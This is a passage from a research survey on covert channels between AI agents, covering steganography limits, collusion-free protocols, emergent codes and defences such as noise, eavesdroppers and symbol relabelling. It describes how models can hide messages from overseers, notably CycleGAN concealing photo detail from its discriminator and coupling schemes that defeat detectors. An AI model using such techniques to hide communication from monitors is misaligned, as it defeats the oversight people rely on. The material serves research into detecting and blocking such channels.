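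Schroeder de Witt objects that a strategic sender will use the remaining capacity for the most damaging fact, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment, but the arithmetic supports it. With 40% of the bits flipped, sending a one-megabyte file takes about 275 million two-way choices, while sending a single yes or no takes about 100, so noise can protect the file without protecting the diagnosis. Schroeder de Witt accepts that lower capacity limits the harm if the damage requires many bits, or if the two parties have no shared idea of which fact matters most.

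### The square-root law

The need to avoid detection can also limit a sender. In a range of settings, the number of bits that a sender can pass undetected grows only with the square root of the number of opportunities to send, a result called the square-root law. In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) proved a version for a sender, Alice, whose line carries only zeros when she is silent. Noise turns some of those zeros into ones. The receiver, Bob, gets a fairly clear copy of the signal, and the eavesdropper, Willie, gets a noisier one.

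Suppose noise flips 10% of the symbols in Willie's copy. Over 10,000 symbols, he expects about 1,000 ones if Alice sends only zeros, and chance typically shifts the count by about 30. Alice can hide a few extra ones in this variation, but Willie would notice several hundred. Over a million symbols, he expects 100,000 ones, and chance shifts the count by about 300. Alice has 100 times as many opportunities to send but can hide only 10 times as many extra ones, so the number of bits she can hide per symbol falls as she transmits for longer.

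Similar reasoning applies to a model whose coded text differs slightly from its normal text. The divergence between the two adds up over independent messages, and when the distortion is small, each message's divergence is roughly proportional to the square of its distortion. To send 100 times as many messages without giving the overseer more evidence in total, the model has to make the distortion in each one 10 times smaller.

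Che and colleagues warn that results of this kind depend on the setting. If Willie doesn't know the exact noise level, he may mistake extra 1s for a slightly noisier line. Che and colleagues proved that Alice's hidden message can then grow in direct proportion to the number of symbols she sends. The law also fails if the sender can match the innocent distribution exactly. Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the hidden payload can then grow at a steady rate without giving the overseer any accumulating evidence.

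The perfectly secure schemes for language models belong to this last case, so the square-root law does not limit them. It may limit a pair of models that develops a code by accident during training, because such a code will probably distort the text a little. To use this limit, the overseer needs a long record of messages and an accurate idea of what the models would write without a code.

### Protocols that leave nothing to choose

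Letting the customer write the bill, and the program's owner accept or reject it, solves Lampson's problem more neatly than a low-capacity bill does. The program no longer chooses the amount, so it can't hide information in it. Collusion-free protocols extend this idea to games with several players.

Secure multi-party computation lets players hold an auction or a card game over a network without trusting a dealer. They exchange encrypted messages that together determine the outcome, and cheats can't falsify it or read other players' cards. But because encryption uses random numbers, each move has many valid encrypted forms. Two dishonest bidders can pass information by choosing among these forms, much as Simmons's sensor did. Replacing a human auctioneer with cryptography may therefore give bidders a new hidden channel.

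In *Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005), Lepinski, Micali and shelat set out to design a protocol that gives players no way to coordinate beyond what the game itself allows. Lepinski's 2006 thesis, *Steganography and collusion in cryptographic protocols*, shows that such a protocol is impossible if players can communicate only by broadcasting messages to everyone. The 2005 solution relied on physical aids, such as sealed envelopes, to settle the random choices in advance. Each move then has only one valid message, which the other players can check.

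In 2008 Joël Alwen, abhi shelat and Ivan Visconti replaced the physical aids with a mediator who relays messages between the players. When a player sends an encrypted message, the mediator passes on a different encryption of the same content, made with fresh random numbers. The receiver therefore sees the mediator's random choices instead of the sender's. If the mediator is dishonest, the players lose the protection against collusion but keep the usual privacy and correctness. The three researchers built two basic cryptographic tools this way, and later work extended the approach to general computations.

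These are the strongest positive results about blocking, because they remove the channel in the protocol entirely, whatever code the players use. Players can still pass information through their moves, for example by choosing between two equally good bids.

This approach is much harder to apply to ordinary language. A cryptographic mediator can replace one message with another because there is an exact mathematical test for whether two encryptions have the same content. Nobody has an equally exact rule for sentences. Even close paraphrases may differ slightly in meaning, so a mediator that swaps one for another may damage honest communication. If it leaves them alone, the sender could use the choice of wording to hide information.

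Designers could instead give the sender a fixed menu of messages. In the game with four doors, a sender who may say only the four compass words has no synonyms to choose from and can pass at most 2 bits per message. The players can still swap the words' meanings, however. For more open-ended work, a menu would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

An overseer who has a copy of the sender's model and its full context could remove the random choices without restricting the language. The overseer would supply the random numbers that the software uses to pick words, run the model again and check that the text matches. The text would then have no min-entropy from the overseer's point of view, so the schemes of Vaikuntanathan and Zamir could not hide a message in it. But if training had built a code into the model's word probabilities, the second run would reproduce the coded text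 and the check would pass.

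## Small networks trained together, and what noise does to their codes

Networks that start with no language can develop a code through training. Most of the experiments that showed this date from 2016 to 2021 and used networks that were tiny compared with today's language models. They are still useful because the researchers controlled everything the networks learned and could study how each code formed.

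### How arbitrary signals become a code

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained networks on a riddle about prisoners and a light bulb. Each day the jailer takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner may flip the switch, and may also announce that every prisoner has now visited the room. If the announcement is true, they all go free, and if it is false, they all die. They can communicate only through the switch, so they need a code for its two positions.

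The networks learned in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they tried messages and became more likely to repeat those that came before a success, much as the urn learners did. In gradient training, the message was a number passed directly from the sender to the receiver. The training software calculated how a small change in that number would change the receiver's error, then adjusted the sender to reduce the error. After training, the software rounded each message to 0 or 1.

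Players trained by reinforcement learning are slow to start a code because neither can benefit until both understand it. If the receiver doesn't yet know what a message means, every message may earn the same reward on average, so the sender has no reason to prefer one. With a gradient, the sender can still learn how each message affects the receiver. With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 games. With four, reinforcement learners that each trained their own network did no better than networks that couldn't communicate.

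Gradient training also worked better than reinforcement learning in a harder game, where each of two networks saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. They could exchange four one-bit messages. Networks trained with gradients developed a binary code for the ten digits, while those trained with reinforcement learning failed. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) lists more than twenty systems that pass gradients from receiver to sender.

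*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used reinforcement learning to train pairs of networks on a simpler game. Both networks saw two photographs, drawn from 463 kinds of object, but only the sender was told which one was the target. The sender chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver had to pick the target. After training, every pair of networks won at least 99% of these games.

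Some senders used only two symbols, even with 100 available. Lazaridou and colleagues found that the two symbols roughly separated living things from other objects. That distinction cannot be the whole code, because it would leave the receiver guessing whenever both photographs showed animals. An overseer who accepted this plausible reading could not explain most of the pair's success in those games.

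Lazaridou and colleagues also tried to make the code readable. The sender alternated between playing the game and learning the English names of 100 kinds of object. If it had been taught the target's name, it used exactly that name in 47% of games, against 1% by chance. The researchers then showed people the pictures and the sender's word from games the receiver had won with new pictures. People chose the right picture 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. All ten people who saw "dolphin" correctly chose a stretch of sea. Teaching the sender English names made the code partly readable, but the receiver still interpreted it much more accurately than people did.

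### Checking that the receiver uses the message

Messages can carry information that the receiver doesn't use. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of networks on small games in which the payoffs changed every round and the players could exchange messages before moving. One network's messages seemed to indicate its next move. In the smallest games, the mutual information between the two was about 0.20, well above the level for random messages.

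Lowe and colleagues then trained the networks with every message replaced by a random one before the other network saw it. The messages could no longer help either network, yet the mutual information was still about 0.20. The correlation arose because each network used the same internal layers to choose moves and messages. When the researchers used a separate network for each task, the mutual information fell to about 0.03.

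A better test is to change only the message and see whether the receiver acts differently. Lowe and colleagues call the size of this effect the causal influence of communication. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message had almost no effect. Each network could already predict the other's move from the payoffs, so the messages added little. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) recommends asking first whether agents use an emergent language in any meaningful way.

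Cutting off the messages is less reliable. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so a receiver may play worse without messages even if they gave it no information. A correlation between the sender's information and its messages gives an overseer reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that a hidden channel is in use. Accidental correlations still matter because Ray expected training to strengthen them into a code.

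### CycleGAN's hidden photographs

In CycleGAN, a system from 2017, two image-translation networks developed a hidden channel that nobody had intended. CycleGAN learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, without training on matched pairs. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated pictures from real ones. F and G score better in training when the discriminators classify their pictures as real.

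A realistic map might still show the wrong place, so CycleGAN's designers also required each translation to be reversible. Training minimizes the cycle-consistency loss:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars measure the difference between two pictures. The designers hoped F would preserve the photograph's meaning by drawing the right roads and buildings.

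But a street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as trees and roof colours, so a map with no hidden data doesn't contain enough information to recover the original photograph. The loss still penalizes every difference between the original and the reconstruction. F can reduce the penalty by encoding the missing details in the map in a form that the discriminator doesn't detect. In communication-game terms, F is the sender, G is the receiver, the discriminator is the overseer, the map is the cover and the missing details are the payload.

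Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They noticed that G rebuilt a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the generated map showed only solid grey there. An ordinary image filter that increased the map's local contrast revealed a fine pattern in the grey area. Real maps lacked this pattern, but the trained discriminator had not detected it.

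Chu and colleagues next added noise to the map. A change of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small to see, altered the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did little harm, so G must have relied mainly on the fine detail. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network might fail on noisy input just because the input is unfamiliar, but that alone would not explain why smooth noise did so little harm.

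Chu and colleagues got the most direct evidence by editing the payload. They made two new photographs by pasting a tree onto a different part of a grass field in each. They recorded how each tree changed the map, then added both changes to the original map. From this edited map, G generated a photograph with both trees. The change for a single tree spread far beyond the tree's position, and adding it to an unrelated map didn't always produce a tree. So an overseer could detect the code without having a simple dictionary for it.

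Chu and colleagues could make G produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. The pattern they needed became fainter during training, as one would expect if the sender and receiver were developing the code together.

Chu and colleagues suggested adding a layer to the map where F could store the missing details. The details could then reach the receiver openly, which would remove some of the reward for hiding them. The extra symbols that an ELK contestant later proposed would work the same way. Image translators still use the original kind of loss, and *CycleDiff* (2025) includes it in a newer type of image generator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as a system satisfying its training requirement without learning the intended translation.

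### Noise and a second discriminator

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, tested two defences. One was to add random noise to the map before G saw it, so that the first part of the loss became:

‖G(F(x) + noise) − x‖

If the noise is about as strong as the hidden signal, G can't read the signal reliably and F gains little by sending it.

The other defence was an extra "guess" discriminator, which received a real photograph and G's reconstruction in random order and had to identify the reconstruction. Bashkirova and colleagues expected this to make hiding easier to detect, because the discriminator could compare two versions of the same scene. But it did not receive the map that carried the signal, whereas the trained eavesdroppers in other experiments try to read the message itself. It also could not have distinguished a perfect reconstruction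 from the photograph, however the information had reached G.

Bashkirova and colleagues tested the system on aerial photographs and frames from a driving video game, which it translated into maps that mark each type of object with a colour. To measure reliance on hidden detail, they replaced each colour in the map with the nearest colour from a standard palette, which removed faint variations, and recorded how much worse the reconstruction became. They also measured how strongly the reconstruction reacted to added noise. Lower numbers are better in every column.

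| Training method | Game frames: reliance on hidden detail | Game frames: sensitivity to noise | Aerial photographs: reliance on hidden detail | Aerial photographs: sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Noise before reconstruction | 9.2 | 94 | 12.3 | 222 |
| Guess discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 7.5 | 235 |

Both defences reduced reliance on hidden detail, and translation became slightly more accurate. For game frames, the share of the map with correct labels, averaged over types of object, rose from 22.6% to 24.0% with noise and to 23.7% with the guess discriminator. A system trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. Some hiding continued, and the model with the guess discriminator still hid information about road markings in the map.

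The comparison is not entirely fair to ordinary CycleGAN, because in most of the defended runs Bashkirova and colleagues also gave the cycle-consistency loss less weight, which by itself reduces the reward for hiding detail. With the guess discriminator, they cut the weights to between a tenth and a fifth of their usual value. They kept the usual weights when they added noise to the aerial photographs, so that run, in which reliance on hidden detail fell by 44%, gives the clearest evidence for a defence.

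Another test suggests that a sender may hide information even when the visible picture has room for it. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to replace one animated actor with another in the same pose. Each picture had exactly one correct counterpart, so a correct translation could have kept everything needed to reverse it. The ordinary system was still much more sensitive to noise than the versions with defenses, which they took as a sign of hidden information. A faint copy of the original picture may have been easier to learn than the correct translation.

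### Noise can also strengthen a code

The noise that Chu and colleagues added destroyed a code that had formed without noise. Networks trained with noise can instead learn a code that survives it. Foerster and colleagues added noise during training to get such a code, because their networks had found a way around the limit of one bit per message.

During gradient training, each message was a number on a continuous scale, so a sender could use 0.3 and 0.4 to mean different things. Rounding the messages to 0 or 1 after training would erase the difference. With noise, the receiver can't reliably tell 0.3 from 0.4, so the sender does better if it keeps its messages far apart. In the prisoners' game, messages clustered around the middle of the scale without noise, but split into two groups when Foerster and colleagues added it. The researchers found the noise essential for successful training.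 *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) also adds noise to make the messages more discrete.

The amount of noise needed depended on how much the networks could gain by sending extra information. Identifying a digit from 0 to 9 takes four bits. When Foerster and colleagues allowed only one bit and added mild noise, the networks still sent more than one, and rounding their messages cut performance to about 70% of its training level. With four bits allowed, the same noise was enough to prevent this, and rounding did no harm. Allowing more bits therefore made the noise more effective. Chu and colleagues wanted to add an extra layer to the map for much the same reason.

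Noise can also give a code more structure. Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, trained a sender to describe an object's shape and colour with two symbols. In a compositional code, one symbol gives the shape and the other gives the colour. An arbitrary code might instead assign pairs of symbols to the combinations with no pattern.

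For example, suppose there are four shapes, four colours and four symbols, and noise replaces each symbol with a different one 10% of the time. With a compositional code, one wrong symbol affects only one property, so the receiver gets 90% of the properties right. With a randomly assigned code, one wrong symbol may affect both, and the receiver gets about 85% right. The compositional code does better only if the reward counts partly correct answers, because the receiver gets both properties right 81% of the time with either code.

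Kuciński and colleagues proved that under similar simplified conditions, the best one-to-one codes are exactly the compositional ones. They then trained networks on images, repeating the training from 100 random starting points. Without noise, the codes averaged 0.79 on a measure of structure, where a random code would score below 0.2. With 10% noise the average rose to 0.87, and with much more noise it fell. The receiver's accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased.

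A structured code is easier for an overseer to work out. For four shapes and four colours, the overseer has to learn 8 meanings instead of 16. But the symbols are still arbitrary, and the structure may not match human concepts. When Kuciński and colleagues rewarded the receiver for naming scrambled mixtures of colour and shape, the networks developed codes that were compositional in those mixtures. The researchers caution that under more general conditions, noise might favour unstructured codes that correct errors.

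Noise during training is therefore a weaker defence than one would expect from its effect on a finished code. It worked fairly well against CycleGAN, where the payload was a detailed photograph and the discriminator might have detected any stronger signal. A sender hiding only one bit could repeat it many times. It could also use larger features of the map, such as the placement of a building, which would survive both the noise and the palette test that Bashkirova and colleagues used to measure hiding.

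### Channels that run through moves

Two players can communicate through their moves even if they can't exchange messages. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) gave a sender a secret picture and had it play a video game while a receiver watched. The games included Cartpole, where the player moves a cart to balance a pole, and Pong, where the player hits a ball back and forth.

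The researchers first trained a player to score well while varying its moves as much as possible. They then used a coupling, the technique later applied to machine-written text, to let the secret picture influence each move without changing the player's expected score. The receiver knew how the player usually behaved and inferred the picture from its moves.

Without noise, the sender passed a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white picture (256 bits) through one game of Cartpole, and a 22-by-22-pixel one (484 bits) through Pong. The receiver recovered every pixel while the player achieved the maximum score. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) extends the method to cases where the player gets the secret through a limited link.

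A code that forms through reinforcement learning may carry far less information than a designed one. Sokota and colleagues compared their designed method with a reinforcement learner that had to cross a small grid and signal a secret by its route. With 128 possible secrets, or 7 bits, the learner's receiver identified the right one only slightly more than half the time, even though it always made the best possible guess. The designed method succeeded almost every time. Sokota and colleagues explain that a sender may first learn the single best move and always play it. The receiver then learns nothing by watching, and the sender gains nothing by changing its moves.

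An overseer can disrupt these channels by forcing some moves to be random, but this can also make the player worse at the game. With 5% random moves, the Cartpole player kept its maximum score and the picture had barely visible errors. In Pong, the picture arrived intact, but the player won only about 80% of its games. With 50% random moves, both play and the message failed.

Maze paths were even more robust. In *Steganography in Game Actions*, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained two agents to cross 100 small mazes and rewarded each agent for taking paths that an observer network could recognize as that agent's. Choosing which agent crosses a maze sends one bit. The observer recognized 95 of 99 completed paths from one agent and 91 of 98 from the other. Nearly all of these paths took the minimum 14 steps.

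Chang and Echizen also trained a detector to tell these agents from ordinary ones, without giving it the random settings that the sender and receiver shared. It classified 98% of its training paths correctly but only 54.5% of new ones, which is close to chance. Each set had only 200 paths, so a detector with more training data might do better.

Noise would ruin ordinary play long before it closed this channel. When random moves replaced 40% of the agents' choices, paths grew to about 26 steps, but the observer still identified the agent about 90% of the time. At 90% random moves, about a fifth of the attempts never reached the exit, and the observer was right about 63% of the time. At that accuracy, about 60 completed paths would be enough to send a yes or no with 98% reliability, if the errors are independent.

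### Networks that already know a language

A network without a language has to invent a code to win. A language model starts with a full vocabulary and can often just describe the target, so the network's success can't show whether a language model would abandon readable English. Lazaridou and colleagues' sender, which had learned 100 English names, comes closest to testing this.

Small networks are also trained differently, playing thousands of games together, often with gradients running through the messages. Two language models that exchange text may play only a few rounds, without any change to their weights, so a code would have to develop within the conversation. But they can discuss a code or recall one from their training data, which none of these small networks could do. The small-network results therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on what language models can hide.

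The noise measurements don't carry over directly to language models either. Bashkirova and colleagues could shift every pixel slightly and leave the map readable, but even a small change to a word can change its meaning. Testing the equivalent defence on language models requires rewriting whole messages and measuring what the receiver can still recover.

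## Small networks trained against an eavesdropper or with relabelled symbols

Noise damages a message after the sender has written it. A designer can also change the training so that a private code brings less reward or never forms, either by adding an adversary agent whose success affects the sender's reward or by randomly relabelling the symbols. Researchers have tried both methods with small networks, though mostly to study secrecy or cooperation with unfamiliar partners rather than to block hidden channels.

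### The eavesdropper's place in the reward

Suppose the receiver and an eavesdropper both try to reconstruct what the sender knows. The receiver trains to reduce its own error, L_R, and the eavesdropper trains to reduce its own error, L_E. The sender trains to reduce a combination of the two:

L_S = L_R + w × L_E

When w is zero, this is an ordinary communication game, and the eavesdropper's success or failure doesn't affect the sender's reward. When w is negative, the sender does better if the eavesdropper makes mistakes, so training favours secrecy. A positive w rewards the sender when the eavesdropper understands too, which favours openness.

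A designer can make w negative by accident. Suppose the sender is penalized whenever an overseer decodes a hidden message. The sender can avoid the penalty by giving up the private code, but it can also switch to a code the overseer can't read and still benefit from helping the receiver. CycleGAN's discriminator put similar pressure on the map-drawing network, whose hidden signal became fainter during training.

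The sender and receiver can keep a secret from a capable eavesdropper only if they have something it lacks. In the game with four doors, an eavesdropper that sees every symbol and trains as long as the receiver will learn the same code and find the prize just as often. Suppose the sender and receiver also share a secret number from 0 to 3, drawn afresh each round. The sender shifts its symbol that many places along the list of symbols, and the receiver shifts it back and wins every round. The eavesdropper sees each symbol equally often whichever door hides the prize, so it wins 25% of the time.

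### Networks that learned to encrypt

Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, tested whether networks could discover such a scheme. The sender, Alice, received 16 random bits and a 16-bit key, and produced 16 numbers. The receiver, Bob, got the numbers and the key, while the eavesdropper, Eve, got only the numbers. In the simplest version of the objective, w was −1.

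That version has a flaw. If Alice and Bob made Eve wrong about every bit, Eve could flip all its answers and be right about every bit. The best result for Alice and Bob is an Eve that does no better than guessing, which means 8 wrong bits out of 16. Abadi and Andersen therefore replaced Eve's term in Alice and Bob's loss with

(8 − Eve's wrong bits)² / 8²

This is 0 when Eve gets 8 bits wrong, about 0.06 when it gets 6 wrong, and 1 when it gets all or none of them wrong.

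Training alternated between two batches of examples for Eve and one for Alice and Bob. In one successful run, Bob learned to read the messages and Eve gradually caught up. Around step 10,000, Alice and Bob found a code that Eve was worse at reading, and by about step 15,000 Bob was reading almost everything while Eve was close to guessing. Changing one bit of the key typically caused large changes in three to six of the 16 numbers, so the code was not a textbook cipher.

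The secrecy was weaker than it looked during training. Six of the 20 runs failed outright. For the other 14, Abadi and Andersen stopped training Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch against each pair. The original Eves had gotten at least 7.3 bits wrong, but the best new Eve for each pair got between 4.67 and 6.97 wrong, with a mean of 6.1. By the capacity formula for flipped bits, an Eve that gets 6.1 bits wrong recovers at least two-thirds of a bit per message, and one that gets 4.67 wrong recovers at least 2 bits. Ten of the 20 runs met Abadi and Andersen's standard for success, which required Bob to make almost no errors and the best new Eve to get at least 6 bits wrong.

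An adversary agent's failure to read a channel during training is therefore poor evidence that nobody could read it. The players adapt to that particular adversary, and a new one may do better. Eve was also trained by comparing each of its guesses with the true message, which an overseer often doesn't have. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) considers an outsider who hears the messages but can't see what the players privately observed. To infer what they saw, the outsider has to know how the game works and assume that the players are maximizing their reward.

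Alice's messages were encrypted but not steganographic, so an overseer could have refused to pass them on. Another of Abadi and Andersen's experiments is closer to a helpful message that carries a second one. Alice received three related values, A, B and C, and had to publish an estimate of a fourth, D, without revealing C. She also sent encrypted numbers that Bob, who had the key, could use to estimate D more accurately. Abadi and Andersen compared Eve with a "Blind Eve" that knew only how C usually varied. Early in training, Eve guessed C more accurately than Blind Eve, but this advantage later fell to zero. The public estimate was only slightly worse than Bob's.

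The networks mostly failed to hide their messages from Eve when they started without a shared secret. Abadi and Andersen gave Bob a private key and had a fourth network compute a public key from it. In most runs, a newly trained Eve could decrypt the messages nearly as well as Bob. One Alice and Bob withstood five new Eves, but Eve broke their code after the pair trained further. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that two agents can create a secret key while an overseer watches, but these networks did not reliably learn a comparable method.

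### Why secrecy is hard to learn

Abadi and Andersen let Alice send any numbers between −1 and 1, which makes learning easier because small adjustments to the message have small effects. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments. In *Scales of AI Covert Communication*, Ding, Engels and Yang trained similar networks whose messages had to consist of 0s and 1s. They began with the smallest case, a one-bit message and a one-bit key. The solution is the one-time pad, which leaves the bit unchanged if the key is 0 and flips it if the key is 1. The transmitted bit looks random to an eavesdropper without the key.

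The sender often got stuck sending 0 every time, which hid the message from the receiver as well. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt effect of rounding to 0 or 1 and to the eavesdropper training against the pair. The structure of the game may also contribute, because if the sender starts to reveal the bit before the receiver has learned to use the key, the eavesdropper benefits as much as the receiver and the sender gains nothing overall.

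When Ding and colleagues programmed either the sender or the receiver to use the key correctly, the other network learned its part. The networks could easily use the scheme but failed to discover it on their own. Their failure is therefore limited evidence about language models, which may already know the one-time pad from their training data.

The same conditions for secrecy appear in a referential game. In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games* (Yu, Mu and Goodman, 2022), a sender had to identify an item for a receiver without revealing it to an adversary. The sender and receiver developed covert signals when they had more training time than the adversary or shared knowledge that it lacked. Shared knowledge can work like a key, as when two bridge defenders can both work out a fact that the declarer can't. An advantage from extra training alone might disappear once the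 adversary had trained for longer. Yu and colleagues also found that training against an adversary produced languages with fewer messages, each with more possible meanings.

### Rewarding the sender when an outsider understands

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, changed the sign of the term and left everything else the same. They trained Alice without an eavesdropper, to maximize

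expected reward + β × I(A; G | S)

Here G, A and S are Alice's goal, move and position. The mutual information measures how much each move reveals about the goal to someone who can see the position. A positive β rewards Alice for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards hiding it.

Alice moved around a five-by-five grid towards either the top left or the top right corner. With β at 0.025, Alice usually turned left or right at once, which revealed the goal. With β at −0.025, Alice went straight up for as long as possible before turning. Both routes were equally short. Strouse and colleagues then trained Bob, who had to reach the same corner and could learn which one it was only by watching Alice. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice had learned to hide the goal. With β at zero, Bob's results fell in between, closer to those with an Alice that revealed the goal.

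In another game, Alice had to fetch a key before opening one of two doors. Each door had its own key, and a master key further away opened both. When rewarded for hiding its goal, Alice learned to detour to the master key in about half of the training runs. Alice never took the master key when it was rewarded for openness or for neither, and in those runs Bob reached the door first or at the same time in almost every game.

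Zero mutual information guarantees secrecy, but high mutual information doesn't guarantee that a particular observer can decode the information, as Strouse and colleagues point out. All 24 perfect codes for the four doors have the same mutual information, so rewarding it would not favour the code that uses English words correctly.

Replacing the formula with an outside network doesn't solve this by itself. If the outsider trains alongside the players, it can learn their private code, and the sender will earn the reward for openness while people still can't read the messages. To favour English, the designer needs an outsider that already understands English and doesn't learn from the players. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) describes a related test, although it did not use the outsider's success as a reward. An observer learned by watching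 one set of senders, then had to interpret others that had trained separately, so memorizing one pair's code would not be enough.

When an outsider joins may also matter. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports that pairs of agents could earn the maximum reward even though the two interpreted the signals differently about half the time. When the researchers added a third agent later, the group could not return to the best results. A designer who wants an outsider to understand the messages probably has to include one before the players settle on a code.

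The closest tests of a positive weight with an actual reader use language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that did the same. The verifier was trained to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check. The sneaky prover's mistakes became more localized, and people with limited time found them harder to spot. The researchers also trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifier, much as Abadi and Andersen had trained new Eves.

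Training one model both to solve problems and to convince a verifier can make it worse at solving them, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another, the translator, to turn the solution into a proof that the verifier can check. At equilibrium, the translator represents the solver's answer faithfully, and the verifier accepts proofs of correct answers and rejects proofs of incorrect ones.

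These experiments reward the sender only for being open about whether the answer is correct. A correct and convincing solution could still carry a second message in its wording, because the verifier isn't rewarded for detecting one. To rule out such messages, the designer would have to test whether the outsider can recover all the information that the receiver can. People cannot check all of that information, which is why the problem of eliciting latent knowledge arose.

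### Four doors with shuffled symbols

Relabelling works even without an adversary that can read the code. If the overseer shuffles the four symbols afresh for every message, a receiver without access to the shuffle picks the correct door 25% of the time, the same as guessing, whatever code the sender uses.

Now suppose the overseer shuffles the symbols only once and keeps the new labels for a whole game of many rounds. If the receiver sees where the prize was after each round, it can learn the new code. In the first round it wins 25% of the time. In the second, there is a one-in-four chance that the same symbol comes up again, in which case the receiver knows the door. Otherwise it has three doors left to choose from. Its overall chance is therefore

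1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

The chance rises as the receiver sees more of the symbols:

| Round | Receiver's chance of winning, one shuffle per game | Receiver's chance of winning, new shuffle each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 69% | 25% |
| 4 | 83% | 25% |
| 5 | 91% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 25% |

Over a long game, one shuffle reduces the pair's wins by fewer than two on average. Networks can learn to recover in this way. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots shuffled the symbols at the start of each game, then kept them fixed. Each game opened with a lesson in which both players saw the same items while the teacher sent a symbol for each. The teacher then saw an item hidden from the student and had to identify it with one symbol. Training with shuffled symbols made networks better at this game with partners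 they had not trained with.

Shuffling the symbols once per game still helps an overseer who can see the prizes, because the players have to rebuild their code in every game and the overseer can learn it as fast as the receiver does. If the overseer can't see the prizes, only the receiver relearns the code.

Randomly relabelling the symbols for every message blocks hidden codes, but it also destroys honest communication. Relabelling is useful only where the players can succeed without relying on arbitrary labels.

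### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used relabelling to train agents that could cooperate with partners they had never met. Agents usually learn cooperative games by self-play, in which the same team trains and plays together, and such teams tend to adopt conventions that nobody else knows. In Other-Play, each agent trains with a partner whose view of the game has been relabelled at random. The pair maximizes the average of

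J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Each of the 24 codes for the four doors averages only 25% against relabelled partners, so Other-Play gives no reward for adopting one.

In a game with ten levers, two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, which works until they meet a partner that settled on a different one. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random score 0.11 on average. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can still identify after the levers are relabelled.

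The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They spend hint tokens to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues relabelled the colours, because swapping them leaves the game unchanged.

Ordinary self-play agents scored 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32 and hardly changed the score with familiar ones, which was 23.93. Adding a task that taught the agents to judge which cards were safe to play raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 17.65 without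 Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 people from a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a strong self-play bot. So in this game, agents could give up many of their private conventions with almost no loss in performance, and people scored higher when playing with them.

### Conventions that survive relabelling

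Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on the labels it shuffles. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this code, just as shuffling the four symbols doesn't affect a code based on whether the sender repeats a symbol. Hu and colleagues call such codes "secretive conventions". The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with unfamiliar partners, but larger networks found a wider range of strategies and scored lower. This is a bad sign for language models, which are much larger and have many more features they could use to build a code.

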